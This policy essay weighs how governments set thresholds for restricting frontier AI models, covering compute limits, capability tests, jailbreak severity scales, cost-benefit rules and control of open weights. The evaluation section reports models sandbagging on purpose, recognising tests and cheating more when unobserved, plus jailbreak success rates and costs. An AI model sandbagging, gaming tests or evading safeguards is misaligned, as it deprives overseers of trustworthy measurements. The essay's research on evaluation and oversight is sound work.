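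Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved about 76 per cent of the visual puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI. With roughly 172 times as much computation per puzzle, it solved about 88 per cent. A government or a rich criminal group could therefore get better results from a model than its training compute suggests, while a student with the same weights and one chip could not.

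For these reasons Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for a regulator to examine more closely. They would accept precautions based on compute alone if a regulator could lift them once they proved unnecessary. The EU's rules mostly fit this advice, since a developer whose model crosses the threshold must test it and can argue that it is safe. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill fits it less well, because it would apply whatever tests showed about a particular model.

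### What a capability test measures

A capability evaluation tests directly whether a model can do something dangerous. For hacking, testers often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text. In a harder test, the model has to write working exploits for real software. The security company Intel 471 cites Anthropic's figures for one such test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times under similar conditions, and in 29 more runs it gained partial control of the processor.

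The jump from 2 to 181 is strong evidence that Mythos Preview is much better at this task, but neither number measures how many computers a criminal could break into. Real companies have several layers of defence and sometimes staff who notice an intruder, and a test program has neither. But even two successes in several hundred attempts could be enough for a criminal, who can test each exploit and needs only one that works.

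Biology is harder to test, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen. Testers use written questions or harmless laboratory work instead, and the two can give very different results. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities. That summer the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, against 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference small enough to be chance. A model can evidently outscore experts on a written test and still be of limited use to a beginner in the laboratory. These results are weak evidence about the risk from the much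 stronger models of late 2026, but they are a good reason not to treat a written score as a measure of harm.

The danger of a closed model also depends on its safeguards, which testers measure separately. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with a chemical weapon. The November 2026 estimates were 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 69 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini and a 25 per cent chance against GPT, though the developer might ban the account before the twentieth attempt.

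*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research group FAR.AI, measures a model's safeguards by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak it reliably into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts. A dollar figure is easier for a legislator to interpret than a percentage, because it suggests who could afford the jailbreak.

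Safeguards also change after release. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio regularly gives models the same 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, to see which they refuse. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent in early November. A regulator relying on release-day tests would have had the wrong figure for that model.

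### Abilities that a test can miss

A test sets only a lower limit on what a model can do. A model that fails with a simple prompt may succeed with better instructions, more time, the right software or some extra training. Evaluators therefore try to bring out a model's full ability, which they call elicitation. If they do it badly, a dangerous model can look safe.

Strong elicitation is especially important before a developer publishes weights, because people who download the model can train it further. In August 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as it could. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers trained the model on biological tasks with a web browser and on capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already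 rated below its "High" level for biological risk. This is much better evidence than a test of the unmodified model would have been, although OpenAI chose the tasks, the comparison and the threshold.

A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2024 the evaluator Apollo Research showed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would deliberately give wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes in a worked example that if a model can do this, every claim about its capability carries an "unmeasurable error". The example therefore relies on physical safeguards that work however capable the model is.

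To sandbag on a real test, a model would have to recognise that it was being tested, and models increasingly do. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within months Chinese models had gone from almost never showing this awareness to showing it almost as much as American models.

Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns how models behave in tests, rather than whether they hide dangerous abilities. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the clearest effect, from a small experiment. On a task that tempted models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when a line in the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The researcher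 calls the work tentative because it took only a couple of days.

Other experiments found weaker or opposite effects. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots and found that suspicion of a test did not systematically change outcomes, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion and in 39 per cent of the others. In one episode the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation and that it might be correct to refuse, but it poured the liquid anyway.

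Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A wrong description of the test's purpose shifted the score in the opposite direction from a correct one.

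A regulator cannot correct a test score by adding a standard allowance for the model's awareness of being tested, because that awareness can make the score too high or too low. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that six ways of measuring this awareness in open models barely agree, so a developer's single figure means little unless the developer says which method it used.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

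Developers will not be able to prevent every jailbreak. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Governments therefore need to be able to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. The scores that security teams use for ordinary software flaws don't help much. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied several of these scoring systems to 56 attacks on language models and found that the scores hardly varied between types of attack.

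After restoring public access to Fable, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It rates a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many different attacks the same technique works for;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
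- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum of the four scores determines an initial level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, as with earthquake magnitudes. This helps justify adding the scores, because adding points on such a scale amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them. But adding them also gives a step in discoverability the same weight as a step in capability gain, and Anthropic gives no evidence that the two matter equally.

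The rater may then use their judgement to raise the level, but not to lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if a fix was unlikely soon, or if an attacker could combine it with another jailbreak. The rule against lowering sensibly guards against wishful thinking, but a company that wanted a lower level could still give lower scores on the four axes.

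Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free program that a vast number of other programs use to keep records of their activity. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a particular line of text. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites Log4j as a case in which a flaw can put millions of systems at risk overnight. In Anthropic's example, the severity of a jailbreak that lets a model find this flaw depends on what other tools can already do. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it.

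A moving baseline is convenient for Anthropic. Amazon's jailbreak would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it, since much weaker models could produce the same demonstration. That rating may well be right, but Anthropic is itself regulated, and it drafted the scale with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell AI models.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this to software companies scoring the flaws in their own products, and favors having an independent body maintain the scale. Its author helped found a competing scale and recommends it, so the article is not neutral either. Its better criticism is that the draft leaves out where a model is being used. A jailbreak that is harmless in a shop's customer service chatbot could be disastrous in an agent that controls the shop's servers. The US government's cybersecurity agency recently stopped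 using severity scores to set deadlines for software repairs, partly because the scores did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw.

The draft also covers only hacking. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises Anthropic's new channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks, which lets researchers publish their findings and warn other companies. It calls for the same for chemical and biological jailbreaks, and suggests that hacking came first because of outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk.

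In late June, before Anthropic published its draft, the Washington think tank CNAS proposed in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the government rate jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. They would judge how many kinds of request it works for, how dangerous the resulting help is, how many people could use it, and whether it works only for a single answer or also for a long task that the model carries out alone. CNAS does not add these judgments into a single score. Its proposed responses range from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access to the model.

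The idea of a scale has since spread. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed one. The objection about companies rating themselves applies to that scale too. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies set hazard levels for whole models, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. It bases this design on the levels American agencies already use for nuclear sites and for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

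### Three harms on four measures

Each of these scales compares dangers of a similar kind. A government that wants one policy for all harmful AI also has to compare a pirated book with an abuse image and a security flaw. The table scores one case of each.

| Case | Number harmed | Reversibility | Likelihood | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pirated library | The owners of roughly 482,000 books | High, since money can replace lost income | Certain, because it happened | Small for each book, since pirate copies were already online |
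| Image models that imitate 128 named victims of child abuse | At least 128 | Very low, since images and weights keep circulating | Close to certain, because the models exist for this | Large compared with photo editing, small compared with other adapted models |
| The Fable jailbreak | Nobody known, potentially a great many | High for access to the model, low for a completed attack | Low, but nobody knows how low | Near zero for what Amazon found, unknown for a universal jailbreak |

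The books case harmed the most people, but its damage is the easiest to undo. The jailbreak has the fewest known victims, but its worst case might be the most harmful. No case is the worst on every measure, so none is clearly the most severe.

Marginal risk also carries a different weight in each row. Low marginal risk is a good reason for leniency towards Fable, because restricting one model does little if hackers can switch to another. But it is a terrible defence for someone who distributes a model of a named child, because each such model wrongs the child separately, even if a hundred others are available. No court would acquit the distributor just because others were doing the same.

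Using money as the common unit for harm produces a ranking that hardly anyone would accept. At $3,000 a book, the library comes to about $1.4 billion. American law lets a victim of child sexual abuse material claim $150,000 without proving a loss, which comes to about $19 million for 128 victims. If the jailbreak carried a one in 500 chance of a $10 billion attack, its expected harm was $20 million. By this measure, the pirated books are about 75 times as severe as the models that imitate abused children. Officials could multiply the figure for each child by a hundred to get a more acceptable order, but they would then be choosing the ranking before doing the calculation.

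## Why is it hard to agree where the thresholds lie?

Two officials can accept the same measurements and still disagree about what to do. Suppose both think there is a 3 per cent chance that criminals will use a new model in a major attack on a country's hospitals, but one wants to stop its release and the other wants to allow it. Neither is necessarily mistaken, because the decision also depends on how bad the attack would be, how much a restriction would help and what drawbacks it would have.

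### When is a restriction worth its cost?

Under a simple rule, a government should restrict a model when p × e × L exceeds C. p is the chance of the harm if nobody restricts the model, e is the share of the harm that a restriction would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. C is the cost of the restriction, including everything useful that people could no longer do with the model. The threshold for p is therefore C ÷ (e × L).

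| Cost of restricting (C) | Size of the loss (L) | Share prevented (e) | Restrict if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $200 billion | 1 | 1% |
| $2 billion | $20 billion | 1 | 10% |
| $2 billion | $200 billion | 0.2 | 5% |

An official who believes the numbers in the first row would restrict the hospital model, since 3 per cent is above the threshold. An official who expects a loss ten times smaller would not. A third official might fear a $200 billion loss but think a restriction would prevent only a fifth of the harm, because most criminals would switch to another model. That official would not restrict it either. A better capability test would not settle the disagreement, because it would help the officials estimate p but would help little with e or C.

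The rule also leaves out individual rights. It adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are, so it would permit a model that imitates an abused child if enough people were willing to pay for it. It leaves out free speech too. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, unlike source code, which programmers also use to express ideas to each other. Lawfare has also published the opposite view, that language models are a form of "pure speech". If courts accepted that view, an American government would need a compelling reason for a restriction and would have to draw it narrowly, even if the restriction clearly did more good than harm.

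Irreversible losses need a separate calculation. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a new open-weight model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would carry an 8 per cent chance of a $200 billion attack. Overall, p is 0.8 per cent, which is below the 1 per cent threshold, so the rule would allow an immediate release with an expected harm of $1.6 billion. But suppose a month of testing would show whether the model was dangerous, and the delay would cost $100 million. Officials would then need to impose the $2 billion restriction only one time in ten, so testing first would cost $300 million on average, including the delay. The developer of a closed model could sell access during the test and stop if the result was bad, but published weights can't be withdrawn, so it makes sense to demand more evidence before an open release than before a closed one.

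### Harms that nobody has seen yet

Estimating p is hardest for events that have never happened. In 2024 the American civil liberties group CDT warned the government against broad regulation of open models based on "speculative risks" and asked for more rigorous research into marginal risk. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the European think tank CFG, warns that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse is not evidence of safety. Both claims can be true, but the two groups disagree about who bears the burden of proof. CDT wants the government to have evidence of danger before it restricts openness, while CFG wants developers to show that an advanced model is safe before they publish it.

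People also disagree partly because they worry about different harms. According to the law professor Farahany, the legal scholar Daniel Ho argues that people who fear biased models favour open weights, which researchers can inspect, while people who fear catastrophe favour closed ones. Ho thinks there is too little evidence for either position and proposes that the government collect reports of actual harm, as American drug regulators do with side effects. This would work well for bias or fraud, which happen often enough to count, but it would reveal little about the chance of a first AI-assisted epidemic.

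Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". If officials wait for the public to demand action, voters will probably support what follows, but officials may then go from ignoring a danger to overreacting. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 post on Hyperdimensional, Ball recalls that seven months earlier a draft executive order had dismissed AI's catastrophic potential as a "purely speculative suspicion". By the time he wrote the post, the same administration had forced Fable off the market.

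Few people deny that a threshold exists. The law professor Lawrence Lessig, a long-time champion of open-source software, thinks the benefit of sharing weights has to be set against the risk of misuse. The Berkman Klein Center's *Not all AI Models should be Freely Available, Argues a Legal Scholar* quotes him as saying, "At some point, that risk is clearly too great." But agreeing that such a point exists doesn't help a regulator decide whether a particular model has reached it.

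### Who pays for a mistake

If a government wrongly restricts a model, the developer and its customers lose out. Ball explains that a developer recoups much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall, so even a few weeks' delay is expensive. Most victims of a wrongly allowed model will be people who never agreed to the risk or shared in the profits. MIRI (2024), which wrote the draft treaty on training, told the US government that developers should not be allowed "to impose extreme risks onto the non-consenting public".

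This difference gives developers a reason to set the threshold too high. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and would lose $2 billion by holding back a model that might cause a $200 billion disaster. The disaster would cost the company at most $10 billion. If it considered only its own money, it would release the model unless the chance of disaster exceeded 20 per cent. For society as a whole, the threshold would be 1 per cent.

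Officials have the opposite incentive. Voters will blame them for an attack they could have prevented, but will rarely notice a medicine that arrives a year late because researchers couldn't use a better model. So officials may restrict models even when the chance of disaster is well below 1 per cent.

### Capable of attack and defence

The choice between a fixed and a moving baseline also changes where a threshold lies. CFG gives the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 kept Claude Opus 4 closed and warned that it might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on a set of general benchmarks, though these could not show whether it was as good at biology. If it was, Anthropic's caution prevented very little. But if every developer reasoned like this, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

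As a dual-use ability improves, its benefits grow along with its dangers. Suppose a new model finds software flaws twice as fast as the last one. Attackers might do twice as much damage with it, but defenders might also prevent twice as much, and a restriction would take away that protection. If the harm and the benefit both double, weighing one against the other gives the same answer as before. A higher score on a hacking test is therefore not enough to justify a restriction, because officials also need to know whether attackers or defenders gain more from the model.

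Attackers probably have a larger advantage in biology than in hacking. A software company can sometimes send its users a fix for a flaw within days, but even a fast vaccine programme takes months to protect a population. That is a good reason to set a lower threshold for help with pathogens than for help with hacking, even if the two could do equal damage.

### Distrust of whoever decides

Some people would oppose a sensible threshold because they don't trust the government to apply it fairly. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls the Trump administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best". It also argues that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic violated the First Amendment because the administration wanted to punish the company.

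The secrecy of the federal review makes such distrust worse. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from both left and right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered.

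People who distrust the government add the expected damage from abuse of power to C. If they put that damage at $8 billion, C rises from $2 billion to $10 billion, and the threshold in the first row of the table rises from 1 to 5 per cent. Two people who agree on everything about a model can therefore disagree about restricting it because they have different opinions of the president.

Distrust of the companies has the reverse effect. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is cautious about new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, but he still doesn't want developers to write their own rules. Ball worries about both governments and companies. He thinks bad outcomes are much more likely if only a few already powerful groups can use the best models, which a strict threshold would tend to cause.

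### Four places to draw the line

In 2024 NTIA, the telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models before deciding whether to restrict them. For each risk, the government would choose indicators, set a threshold for each, and prepare possible responses. It would consider acting once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. The agency found too little evidence either to restrict open weights at the time or to rule out future restrictions.

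NTIA's plan depended on what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. During this time the government could study the closed model and prepare. In March 2024 MIRI estimated the lag at about two years and suggested that weights comparable to the closed models of the day might be available by early 2026. Four months later, Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which roughly matched GPT-4. By late 2026 the runway was only months long, which is rarely enough time to pass a law.

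The US government has kept NTIA's conclusion about open weights but not its method. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted open ones. The department thought the benefits of publishing open weights "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*). The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, but its own review in August 2026 also exempted open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The administration has not published any thresholds like the ones NTIA had in mind.

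In 2024, MIRI proposed a stricter standard. It thought a developer should publish a model's weights only if it could be confident that they would not cause significant harm. MIRI accepted that existing models probably could not cause a catastrophe, and that open access helped safety researchers. But it argued that no method could rule out dangerous capabilities, even after training, and that people who download a model may find ways to make it more capable. By that reasoning, no developer of a powerful model could meet the standard, so it amounts to a ban on publishing such models.

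The rule shows why MIRI's position is so strict. If extinction would kill eight billion people and each life is valued at $10 million, a $2 billion restriction is worthwhile when it removes a one-in-40-million chance of extinction. Nobody can measure a probability that small. MIRI has since moved its threshold to an earlier stage. Its 2025 draft treaty would forbid large training runs whether or not the developer planned to publish the weights.

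Other groups want governments to regulate what people do with models. Lorica would by default apply existing law within each industry. CDT argues for openness partly from the history of open-source software, which is in 96 per cent of code bases. It cites a Harvard Business School estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software didn't exist. Industry groups still make similar arguments. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

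The events of 2026 weakened the case for regulating only uses. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the models that attacked Hugging Face and government websites were still in development or testing. No customer had misused them, and a threshold that applied at release would have come too late. Although Lorica generally prefers existing law, Lorica now supports security requirements for training, monitoring for unauthorised activity by AI agents, and reports of serious incidents involving internal models.

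In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also doubt that regulating uses of AI is the mild option. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write one, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement.

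Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate large developers. Their sample law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general AI. They argue that legislators can define this spending more easily than training compute. A compute rule has to specify, for example, whether to count failed training runs or the computation that another model used to produce training data. A rule that applies only to models with dangerous capabilities gives developers a reason not to look for those capabilities.

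Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't come from any single model. For example, a spy might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. California's SB 53, signed later in 2025, partly follows this approach, since its strictest duties depend on a developer's revenue as well as on compute.

The main weakness of this approach is that small companies may eventually be able to build very dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to this. They mention strict limits on possession and use, but worry about personal liberty and doubt that such limits would work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about investing in the defence of critical infrastructure.

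In 2026 Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, still preferred to regulate companies rather than models, and he also proposed government-licensed private auditors. His new job gives him an interest in the outcome, but he had made his main argument before taking the job.

The thirty-person company from the first section, whose model could guide a beginner through making a contagious pathogen, shows how much these positions differ.

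| Position | What triggers action | What would happen to the company |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA in 2024 | An indicator crosses a threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweigh the benefits | The government could block publication if it had set a threshold in time |
| MIRI in 2024 | Nobody can confidently rule out significant harm | It could not publish the weights |
| Regulating use | Somebody misuses the model | Nothing, though the police could arrest a user who tried to make the pathogen |
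| Ball and Ramakrishnan | The developer spends over $1 billion a year | Nothing, because it is too small |

### Why copyright and child abuse law had it easier

Lawmakers could write copyright and CSAM law without agreeing on the probability of a disaster. In an ordinary copyright case, somebody has already copied the work, and the court can estimate the harm from the price of a licence. The owner's consent is also a simple test of whether the copying was legal. If the court makes a mistake, a later payment can usually correct it.

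Legislators could agree to ban CSAM because almost nobody thinks society loses anything useful when people can't have abuse images. If a ban takes away nothing useful, any chance of harm justifies it. Even so, legislators have moved the line. The United States raised the age below which a sexual image is illegal from 16 to 18 in 1984, and England did the same two decades later. Any exact age is somewhat arbitrary, but courts can apply the rule by checking a birth certificate. Agreement breaks down when people would lose more from a ban, as with bans on invented images that involve no real child, or on general image models that millions of people use lawfully.

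Fair use is copyright's version of the threshold problem. American judges must weigh four factors, but the statute doesn't assign them weights. In a lawsuit that began in 2010, everyone agreed that Google had copied about 11,500 lines of Oracle's code for its Android phones. A jury found this fair, an appeals court found it unfair, and in 2021 the Supreme Court found it fair by six votes to two.

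The two Californian judges who ruled on AI training in June 2025 disagreed in a similar way about how much a predicted effect on the market should count. Alsup compared training a model on books to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because one person with a model can produce countless competing works and a schoolchild can't. Courts can take ten years to settle such a question because a developer that loses can still pay for what it copied, but they could not take that long to decide whether a model's help with pathogens was acceptable.

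### Agreeing on the line in advance

People are more likely to agree on a threshold before they know whose model will cross it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the federal review will cover its model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a licensing system may be necessary, but calls the order against Fable "entirely arbitrary". Ball adds that the government will refuse every request for a general release as long as nobody knows what would make a model safe enough.

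A published threshold can go out of date quickly. Ball thought that a safety standard published in June 2026 might be irrelevant by September. Legislators could avoid this by fixing the level of acceptable risk and letting experts update the tests. Aviation regulators have long required that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system be no more likely than about once in a billion flight hours, even though aircraft and tests have changed greatly. AI regulators could not yet verify such a precise figure. But if they published a rough limit, such as a 1 per cent chance of a $200 billion loss, critics could dispute the government's estimate for a particular model without reopening the debate over how much risk is acceptable.

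### Who should do the testing?

Independent evaluators could reduce disagreement about p, though they have no special authority on how much a society should sacrifice for safety. Ball wants private organisations to do most of the evaluating because they can pay technical experts more than the government can. The government would license these organisations, and separate ones could cover hacking, biology and AI research. A certificate might protect a developer from some liability or be a condition for selling to the government. Ball concedes that these auditors would at first only check whether developers follow their own safety plans, but expects better standards to emerge from experience.

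Lorica supports independent testing but warns against copying credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad mortgage investments received top grades. He prefers Underwriters Laboratories as a model because it has independent standards and a long tradition of testing how products fail.

An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to reduce the conflict of interest. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some factories to have auditors assigned at random instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then polluted less. AI developers could pay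 into a similar fund, but random assignment would be harder because few organisations can test a frontier model properly.

### Expiry dates and appeals

An expiry date limits the harm from restricting a model by mistake. It also suits the speed of AI development, since a restriction that is worthwhile in June may achieve nothing by December if other models have caught up. Officials who want to renew a restriction should have to produce new evidence, or renewal may become routine. Congress put a four-year limit on parts of the Patriot Act of 2001, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of 11 September, then repeatedly renewed some of those parts until they lapsed in 2020.

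A right of appeal would help people who distrust the officials. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should have free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film licensing in *Freedman v Maryland* (1965). The censor must prove that a film is unlawful, can hold it back only for a short, fixed time, and must allow a prompt court decision. An AI regulator could follow the same procedure, with judges examining secret evidence in private.

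The appeal would have to be fast. A developer that earns much of its money in the first few months gains little from winning a year later, and the order against Fable ended before any court ruled on it. Appeals also usually protect only the developer. People whom a release might harm have no licence to defend, and once the weights are public, a court can't undo the release. A regulator could help them by publishing its reasons for permitting a release of weights a few weeks before the permission takes effect, so that outside scientists have time to challenge the decision.

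## Can a government suppress a model whose weights are public?

A court can't undo the release of a model's weights, but a government can try to make the file hard to find and risky to use. In August 2026 MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued for doing this to models that fail a safety review. He was answering the AI reporter Tony Peng, whom he quotes saying that published weights are "shared globally in minutes". Peng thinks a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would download the model.

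MacCarthy replies that opponents of gun control have long made the same argument. Governments ban guns anyway, as they ban copyright infringement and child pornography. None of these bans prevents every violation, but he says gun bans have greatly improved public safety. He expects a banned model to go underground, where ordinary companies would find it about as attractive as stolen credit cards.

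Peng mostly has determined criminals in mind, while MacCarthy is thinking mostly of ordinary companies and casual users. Each could be right about the group he has in mind, so a ban's value depends on which group does the damage.

Guns are the weakest of MacCarthy's three comparisons. When Australia's government bought and destroyed about 650,000 guns after a massacre in 1996, the owners no longer had them, whereas someone who hands over a file can keep a copy. Like model weights, songs and abuse images are files, and there is good evidence of what happens when governments try to suppress them.

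### Where the law can act

Between the developer and the user, the law can act at five main points.

| Point of control | Whom it stops | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model-hosting sites | People who want an easy download | Anyone with a copy, or who uses a foreign site or file sharing |
| Cloud providers | People who must rent chips to run the model | Owners of chips, customers of foreign clouds, users of small models |
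| Businesses that use the model | Companies that obey the law | Criminals and hobbyists |
| Chips | Developers of the next large model | Everyone who already has this one |
| The developer, before release | Everyone | Users of models from countries without the rule |

A US order could apply to Hugging Face, an American company. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread. The developer can also offer a safer replacement, so people have less reason to look for the old model.

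The hosting site would have to find the altered copies too. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count thousands of models on Hugging Face whose safeguards somebody has deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. A site can recognise an exact copy of a file by its digital fingerprint, but any retraining changes the fingerprint. Subtler methods can trace a model's ancestry, though the UK AI Security Institute thinks people can evade them with some effort. An American order also would not bind ModelScope, a large hosting site that Alibaba runs in China.

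A government can better stop people from using the very largest models by going through cloud companies. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. An Nvidia B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least six of them. Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November, so a server with eight would cost about $58 an hour. A criminal gang could easily afford that, but it would need an account, which an American cloud company could close.

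To close the accounts of customers running the model, a cloud company would have to know what its customers were running, and it doesn't normally look. Many hospitals and law firms choose open-weight models to keep their data private, and they would lose some of that privacy if cloud companies had to inspect their work. Inspection also wouldn't catch anyone who runs a smaller model on a laptop.

Businesses are the easiest users to stop, because they have lawyers and must protect their assets and reputations. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor, which used the models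 for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

The committees found much of this use hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. They recommend an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product. Such a list would help with one of their main worries, that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers. Congress once had to create a $5 billion programme to replace telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. But if the worry is hacking, stopping DoorDash from using a model would not prevent it, and Peng's objection is correct on that point.

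In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, compares AI with drink-driving. Governments set safety standards for carmakers, license drivers, limit their blood alcohol, and can take away a bar's licence. Buytaert would similarly give each company in the AI supply chain duties over what it controls, so whoever builds an AI agent would answer for what it can delete or buy without a person's approval. This is a sensible way to prevent accidents, but a criminal who builds an agent for fraud will give it whatever permissions it needs.

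### Chips, and the developer's last chance

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, former State Department lawyer Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, "but only at the right chokepoints".

Restricting published weights is a poor way to control a model. American export rules have long exempted software that anyone can freely obtain, and the January 2025 rule, since withdrawn, likewise exempted open weights. Just Security argues that controls on open models would defeat the purpose of openness by making developers check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

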